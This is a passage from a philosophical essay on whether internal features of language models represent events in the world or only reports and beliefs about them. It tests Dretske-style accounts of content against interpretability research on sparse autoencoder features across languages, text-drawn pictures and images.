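Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, somewhat tentatively, that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough to give a state a function that involves the world. There are far more possible wordings than situations, so a network that stored every wording separately would need many more parameters than one that tracked the situation and worked out the likely wordings from it. Efficient prediction therefore favours states that track what the different wordings have in common. This resembles Dretske's argument, except that here the variety of inputs explains why a state like V would develop.

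In the volcano case, though, the wordings share both the eruption and the report, and the report is more useful for prediction. After a report of an eruption, the next paragraph will probably mention ash and evacuations, whether or not the report is true. A network that gave a mention of ash a lower probability because it had information that the report was false would usually predict the text less well. Williams makes the general point that this kind of training is not affected by whether a likely continuation is false. Information about the truth would improve prediction only where the truth affected what someone wrote, for example in a later correction.

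Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example of a network that acquires world-involving states from prediction alone is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, a separate program could determine from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When other researchers altered this activity as if a piece had changed sides, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

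Different orders of moves can lead to the same position in Othello, so several routes lead to Othello-GPT's state for that position. But under the rules, a list of legal moves determines the position, so the list can't misreport it, and there need not even be a physical board. Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that a network can track what many token sequences have in common, but poor evidence that it can track a cause that the text might misreport.

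Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on the later stage of training, in which people compare a model's answers. If these people prefer accurate answers, the training favours internal states that help the model produce them, and accuracy depends on how the world is. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they are explaining what gives the states their content, not what makes the models so capable, and that a small amount of training can affect content without making a model much more capable.

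This reply seems fair, but it does not remove the link that all the routes share. If every judge believed the fabricated report about Mount Kessa, they would prefer answers that repeated it, and training would reinforce the states behind those answers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that a model's history of selection gets its connection with the world from human raters. A worm, by contrast, affects the toad's eyes and also feeds the toad, so a toad that snaps at cardboard stays hungry however much the cardboard looks like a worm. In the training that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, an eruption can affect what the model receives and which outputs earn a reward only through what people believe or write.

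*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, an abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reaches a similar conclusion. On this view, features in a model that has only learned to predict text represent which words tend to appear together. Later training on people's judgements shifts the features towards representing human beliefs, as people express them in text. V would then mean something like *people believe that Mount Kessa has erupted*.

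Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the judges are looking for truth, and that training only uses their approval to select for it. But as Neander accepted in the toad's case, a system selected for doing one thing by doing another is selected for both, so the judges' beliefs would still be candidates. Engineers could remove that link by having a model forecast eruptions and scoring the forecasts automatically against a seismometer. The volcano would then affect the model's training without going through anyone's opinion.

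Williams suggests a way to test which of two closely matched structures a model relies on. In ordinary text, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so the statistics of the text don't match the facts about capitals. Researchers could adjust a model's internal activity to match either the statistics or the facts more closely and see which adjustment improved its performance more. For V, the informative cases would be those in which reports don't match actual eruptions and the text contains some clue to the mismatch. A perfect fabrication would be useless for this test because the model receives nothing that could reveal it.

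### A list of 10^5000 strings

Dretske's learning argument requires the list of stimuli that can produce a state to grow. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and inputs of up to 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^5000 possible inputs. That list is finite, though no one could write it out, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Once training ends and the weights stop changing, each string on the list either activates V or doesn't. The strings that activate V form a fixed set, and their disjunction is true exactly when V is active. The network's list therefore closes when training ends, usually before anyone starts to use the network, whereas the animal's list in Loewer's objection closed only at its death.

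An eye also has a finite list of possible inputs, because it has a limited number of receptors and each can respond in a limited number of distinguishable ways. It matters more whether anything could have given V the function of responding to the particular strings on the network's list. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains at most about 10^13 stretches of 1,000 tokens. But a single report with 20 places where any of ten words would fit has 10^20 versions, and V might respond to nearly all of them. Training can't have selected V for its responses to those strings one by one, because the network never received most of them. It must have selected V for responding to something the training texts share with new ones.

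This is a good reason to reject the long list as V's content. It also makes V more like the visual system of Schulte's toad, which can cope with new combinations of size and distance. But it gives no reason to prefer the eruption to the report as V's content, because a new string that truly reports an eruption shares both with the old strings.

### New signs

Further training could add to the list. Suppose engineers train the network on alerts from a heat-detecting satellite, in which the code K7 marks an eruption of Mount Kessa. At first K7 has no effect on V, but it keeps appearing next to reports of eruptions, and eventually it activates V on its own, much as the kangaroo rat learns the scent of a rattlesnake. If V has had the same function throughout, that function can't have been to indicate something on the original list.

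A constant function is harder to argue for here than in the rat's case. The rat needs to avoid snakes all its life, whereas engineers may train a network first to predict text and later to please its users. If later training redirects features from word statistics to human beliefs, as *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds, V's function changes. Training can also change weights throughout the network, so it may be unclear whether the feature that responds to K7 afterwards is still V.

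A network can also learn to use K7 without changing its weights. A user might start a prompt with "K7 means that Mount Kessa is erupting", or with 20 dated entries in which K7 always accompanies a report of an eruption, and then enter K7 alone. Researchers call this in-context learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that in-context learning can work like a small training process within a single run of the network. They argue that this process could select patterns of activity because they are useful in a task that concerns the world.

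Whether K7 is a new sign depends on what we count as the stimulus. If the stimulus is the whole prompt, the 20 entries followed by K7 were already one of the 10^5000 strings. That string would have activated V when training ended, so the list has not grown. If the stimulus is only K7, and the network's responses to the earlier entries count as part of its internal state, then K7 has become a trigger.

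If we count only K7, the network looks more like the rat, whose past encounters with snakes are not part of the scent it smells now. But the rat keeps what it has learned, while the network needs the entries in its input every time. When the next user opens a new prompt, K7 again has no effect on V. For a network with fixed weights and no other memory, it therefore seems more accurate to count the whole prompt and say that the list stays closed.

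On either way of counting, K7's connection with eruptions comes from what the user typed, which could be a lie. An image would give V a different kind of route. Suppose engineers add a webcam pointed at Mount Kessa, and its pictures produce five of V's next 25 occurrences without any text about an eruption. The probability that V arose from text is then only 20/25. By Dretske's argument, V would no longer represent even the broad condition that some text indicates an eruption.

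Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless hold that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a network's states to be about the world. Engineers build many image-reading models by taking a finished language model, leaving its weights unchanged and training only a component that converts images into a form the language model can use. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that such a model inherits whatever connection with the world the language model already had, and that the new component adds nothing to it. So on their view, a webcam that gave V a route without text would not change what V is about unless training had also selected V for responding to the images.

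## What do experiments show about features that respond to varied inputs?

Feature V is hypothetical, but researchers have tested real features with translations, paraphrases and pictures. They usually extract these features with a sparse autoencoder, a simpler network that learns to reconstruct the original network's activity at some layer as a sum of a few patterns from a very large set. Each pattern is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

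### The same features in several languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced its computation with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Of 27 features that seemed independent of language, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the researchers' diagram of the computation for every prompt.

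They then replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used, although the new features had to be six times as strong as normal. Later parts of the network therefore use the same features in all three languages, and this replacement is better evidence of that than finding the features active together. The features stay constant over strings with no obvious pattern in common, since the tokens for "small" in different languages need not resemble each other. But no event caused these prompts, in the way an eruption causes a news report, so the features had no distal cause to track.

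Lindsey and colleagues also compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 60 features were active in English, 50 in French and 30 in both, the overlap would be 30/80, or about 0.38. In the middle layers, translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, while the first and last layers were much more specific to one language. Shared tokens might explain some of the overlap between English and French, which have many word-parts in common, but they could hardly explain the overlap between English and Chinese, which share little text beyond numerals and the odd name. Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was largest for pairs that don't share an alphabet, such as English and Chinese.

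Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that overlap also increases with the length of the text. Longer texts might overlap more simply because they contain more stray activity, so they compared single sentences from matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, whereas in unrelated paragraphs the first sentences overlapped more. We would expect this if features depend increasingly on what a paragraph is about as the network receives more of it. The result is preliminary, but it fits the view that a feature's proximal stimulus is the whole sequence so far.

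One might suspect that a network trained mostly on English just translates everything into English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models of their own on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text. They scored each feature by the entropy of its activity across languages:

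H = −Σ p log p

where p is the proportion of the feature's active texts that are in a given language. On a scale from 0 to 1, a feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is equally active in two of the five scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. A model that had never received any English had the same pattern.

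A high score does not show that a feature responds to the same subject in every language. A feature for numerals could score 1 entirely because of a simple pattern in the tokens. Harrasse and colleagues also traced individual sentences and found groups of features that responded to equivalent words in different languages. These groups were mainly in the middle layers, partly because the early layers process spelling. For example, the tokenizer often splits Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers must recombine.

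Other features depend on the language of the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that such features can identify a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool. This is compatible with Dretske's view, since early visual states, such as a photoreceptor's, are not constant either.

The translation experiments count against identifying a feature's content with any particular string. They do not help us decide whether the feature represents an eruption or a report of one, because a faithful translation keeps the report the same.

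### Eyes made of punctuation

In another *Circuits Updates* post, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) looked at pictures made of text. Some were faces built out of punctuation marks, and others were SVG code, which describes a drawing by listing its shapes and their coordinates. The researchers had removed all labels and comments from the drawings. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the "@" that served as an eye in a punctuation face, and for the small circle that served as an eye in the code.

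The feature's activation depended on the surroundings. An "@" by itself did not activate it, but an "@" below a few lines of a head did. The researchers also tested the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a drawing of a dog written as code. Similar features mostly stayed active when they changed a shape's colour or size. When they moved an eye to the top of the code, where nothing yet suggested an animal, activation on the eye dropped. When they moved the curves of the dog's mouth away from its eyes, a feature for mouths became most active on the dog's red collar.

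A relation within the input could explain part of this. The rule *a small circle that comes after a large one* doesn't refer to eyes and still holds when the colours change, much like the ratio of luminances in Balthazar's objection. But it doesn't cover the word "eye" or its French and Chinese equivalents, so the proximal candidate has to be a disjunction again.

The experiment shows a striking constancy across strings, but every string arrives through the same channel, text. There may also be no route from an eye in the relevant sense, because Claude wrote most of the drawings and no particular pair of eyes caused them.

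The features also affect what the model produces. Tarng and colleagues found a feature for smiles using ordinary sentences. When they suppressed it while the model was copying a smiling face, the model produced a frown. This is some evidence that the feature's connection with smiles is more than an accident of labelling, though the output was again text.

### Features with gaps

Researchers usually label a feature by the inputs that activate it, but this doesn't show how many similar inputs it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 texts that activated the feature and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the proportion of new texts that also activated it.

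Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, most were active for more than half of the new texts, but 82 (about 6 per cent) were active for half or fewer, including 23 that were active for a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts did not explain these failures. Human judges who did not know which texts were which rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its usual triggers, compared with 83 per cent of genuine triggers. Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and those that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own triggers. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled, so the results may not apply to the rest.

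A feature with low sensitivity can still carry information in Dretske's sense. Sensitivity is Pr(R | F), the probability that the feature is active given a suitable input, while Dretske's definition concerns Pr(F | R). If a smoke alarm misses half of all fires but never sounds without one, its sounding still carries the information that there is a fire. Low sensitivity does reduce constancy, however. If a feature is active for one report of an eruption but not for a paraphrase, it may be responding to the wording.

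Some gaps in what a feature responds to come from the autoencoder, not from the network it is supposed to describe. According to *A is for Absorption* (2024), this can happen because an autoencoder's training favours using as few features as possible at a time. Since every pig is a mammal, the autoencoder can use one fewer feature if its pig feature represents both and its mammal feature stays inactive for pigs. The mammal feature then responds to every mammal except pigs. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a feature for words beginning with S might respond to 95 per cent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent.

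The feature for S-words still has a Pr(F | R) of 1, so Dretske's test gives the natural answer, *begins with S*. A theory that matches content to the exact set of triggers would give the odd answer *begins with S, apart from these exceptions*. The language model may have no such exceptions, because *A is for Absorption* proves that, when one feature implies another, leaving exceptions of this kind improves the autoencoder's score in training.

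Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another source of gaps when they used paraphrases to test features in GPT-2, a small, old model. Their autoencoders score every feature and keep only a fixed number of those with the highest scores. Suppose an autoencoder keeps three features, and one for volcanic ash ranks third with a score of 4.1, while the fourth scores 4.0. If a paraphrase lowers the 4.1 to 3.9, the volcanic ash feature drops out, although the network's activity has hardly changed. In one of their autoencoders, features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for those farthest from it.

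As Huang and colleagues made the autoencoders larger and let them keep more features, the sensitivity of common features fell only from 0.998 to 0.956, while that of rare features (those active between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time) fell from 0.650 to 0.585. A change to the autoencoder's training raised the sensitivity of rare features by nearly 9 percentage points, so the language model did not cause all of the loss. V, a feature for eruptions of one particular volcano, would be much rarer, and Huang and colleagues left such features out of their averages. The best evidence for constancy is therefore about common features.

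Two other results call for caution. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared original and altered versions of 1,000 prompts and found that changing the text around a passage altered the set of active features more than small edits did. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that autoencoders with different random starting values find some features in common but miss other interpretable ones. A feature that varies across inputs may therefore just be a poor description of a constant state.

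### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known feature of this kind is one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic reported in 2024 in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that accepted images as well as text. The feature was active for mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages, and for images of it. Anthropic also reported features for cities, people and chemical elements. Templeton et al. (2026) note that the features generalised to images even though the autoencoders used to find them, which had up to 34 million features, learned only from text.

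This is evidence of a second channel, since a photograph of the bridge can activate the feature even if no one has written about the bridge. By Dretske's argument, the feature's content therefore isn't *some text mentions the bridge*. Pixels and tokens also share no simple pattern that the feature could represent instead. A more natural rival to the distal reading would be *here is a depiction of the bridge*, which covers photographs, paintings and descriptions. The depiction is the visual counterpart of the report in the volcano example.

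False alarms are the more serious difficulty. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the input has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples hides this. If R is *any* activity of the feature, Pr(bridge | R) is below one half, and R carries no information about the bridge by Dretske's definition. It seems reasonable to count only strong activity as R, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

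It is also uncertain how often text and images activate the same feature. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the 1 per cent of features in LLaVA 1.5 that were most active for an image of something with the 1 per cent most active for its name. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes it examined, a finding it presents as preliminary. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) studied models that place images and captions in a common space, and found that most features responded to only one of the two. Pairs of features, one for images and one for text, connected the two by being active for related inputs. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) likewise reports that separate autoencoders for images and text had the lowest reconstruction error.

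When two features are paired, each has only one channel. Similarly, the kangaroo rat might have had separate states for the sight and the scent of a snake. Dretske's argument could apply only if we found a later state that both features produce.

### Connecting pictures to a network trained on text

Claude 3 Sonnet could already process images when Anthropic examined its features, so we can't learn from them what happens when a text-only network first receives pictures. For such a network, an image encoder that has already learned to process images produces a list of numbers for each patch of a picture. A component called the connector then converts these lists into inputs that the text-only network receives in place of token embeddings.

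In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann and colleagues connected an image encoder to a language model whose weights they left unchanged. According to *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), they found that units deeper in the language model, rather than the connector itself, turned pictures into something like words. These units responded to particular visual concepts and affected the captions that the model produced.

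Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, repeated the idea with sparse autoencoders. They left the language model Gemma 2 2B and the image encoder CLIP unchanged and trained only a linear connector, on about 1.26 million examples. Because Gemma was unchanged, they could use autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on its text activity. They then checked, on 1,000 examples, whether the features a picture activated matched its contents. The matches increased steeply in the middle layers and levelled off around layer 18 of 26, where the autoencoders could also reconstruct the image activity with few errors.

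So a picture of a dog can activate a feature that the network learned from text alone. The picture provides a second channel to an existing feature, which is the closest experimental parallel to adding a webcam to V.

A linear connector can only stretch, rotate and mix the numbers it receives, so it can't recognise dogs by itself. But CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, and might have organised its output by words from the start. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *LatentLens* by including DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text. They compared the activity for each image patch with the language model's activity for words in millions of captions, and used a judge model to check whether the nearest words fitted the picture. Across 15 models, the words fitted for 68 per cent of patches on average, compared with 32 and 24 per cent for two older methods.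 The results with DINOv2 were also consistently high, though its models wrote worse captions, averaging 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8 for models with the other encoders.

Krojer and colleagues also found that image activity in the first layers most resembled text activity from the middle layers. This may explain why Venhoff and colleagues found so few matches in the early layers, since they compared each layer only with text features from the same layer. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also reports a gap between the connector's output and the language model's activity in early layers.

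However, image activity can resemble the right words without activating the same features as those words. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same late convergence in two Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the text autoencoders could not rebuild the image activity well at any layer, and few of the active features matched the picture. Yet Krojer and colleagues had found plenty of suitable nearest words in a closely related Llama model. A connector can therefore let a language model describe pictures without activating the matching features that researchers have identified from text.

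Kravets and colleagues then changed the connector's training, adding a penalty for any image activity that the text autoencoders couldn't rebuild. The matches in Gemma 2 2B roughly tripled, and those in Llama rose to a similar level. To check that the features were doing something, they edited the activity for the patches that showed an object, such as a cat. They either subtracted the text feature for it or added one for something else, such as a dog, and asked the model what was in the picture. These are the results for 100 images, with DINOv2 as the encoder and Gemma 2 2B as the language model:

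| Edit and type of connector | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove object, ordinary connector | 10 | 2 | 88 |
| Remove object, connector with penalty | 47 | 49 | 4 |
| Replace object, ordinary connector | 3 | 0 | 97 |
| Replace object, connector with penalty | 59 | 28 | 13 |

In a partial success, the model's description changed as intended but also mentioned things that weren't in the picture. With CLIP as the encoder, the penalty made failures *more* common. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's tendency to spread information about an object over patches that don't show it.

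The successes thus depend a good deal on how the connector is trained. The feature already exists, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that pictures will reach it in a form that lets it control what the model writes. A simple pattern common to pixels and tokens is not a plausible explanation of the successes. The better proximal rival is the one that Garson's association mechanism faced, *whatever has regularly accompanied the existing triggers*. The connector learns from pictures and text about them, so if every training caption had called volcanoes bonfires, pictures of eruptions would have activated the feature for bonfires.

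A webcam connected in this way would give V its route without using text, but the network would have acquired that route through text. This doesn't affect Dretske's 1981 argument, which concerns only current causes. A theory based on function also has to account for how the connector learned, and the words people wrote are still part of that explanation.

### Do text and image networks come to agree?

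Connectors are easier to understand if networks trained separately on text and on images already organise things in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow, whether they learn from text, images or something else. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it were true, a text-only network might represent the world much as a network trained on images would, and its lack of a second channel would seem less important.

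Their main evidence came from 1,024 pairs of images and captions. For each pair, they found the 10 images most similar to its image, as measured by an image network, and the 10 captions most similar to its caption, as measured by a language model. They then counted how many of the 10 images came from the same pairs as the 10 captions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Back into Plato's Cave* with DINOv2 and a language model called OpenLlama. They found an agreement of 0.135, or between one and two neighbours out of 10 on average. Chance would give about 0.01.

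Koepke and colleagues then searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs, and agreement between the image network and the language model fell to 0.008. In the original, smaller set, a picture of a car might have had only one other car to be similar to, which would be its nearest neighbour in both networks. In a large set, its nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in the image network, but a caption about the same model of car in the language model. Two image networks, or two language models, still agreed on between 35 and 62 per cent of neighbours in the larger sets, so the number of candidates doesn't fully explain the fall. Agreement between text and images stayed stable when the nearest 1 per cent of the set counted as neighbours, however large the set was. Longer captions increased agreement, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

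Another criticism concerns the claim that agreement grows with a network's size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for the tendency of larger networks to score higher by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend then largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity but remained for measures of which items are neighbours. Koepke and colleagues answer that these neighbourhoods were so large, about 1 per cent of the set, that they too reflect only broad categories. Judging by the results with 15 million pairs, this seems right.

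Both kinds of network still group dogs with dogs and cars with cars. This is a correlation between two networks rather than a second channel, because no state in either network receives both text and images. Each network's grouping can be explained without anything distal, since photographs of dogs look alike and captions about dogs share words. The agreement between the two groupings does need explaining, and the obvious explanation is that there are dogs, which people both photograph and write about. But the people who wrote the captions also decided what to call a dog, so their categories may be part of the explanation.

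The agreement is also too coarse to help with V, because it concerns kinds of things, whereas V is supposed to represent that a particular volcano has erupted. And the captions in these tests were supposed to describe their images, so the results don't indicate how a language model would treat a false caption, such as one reporting an eruption that didn't happen.
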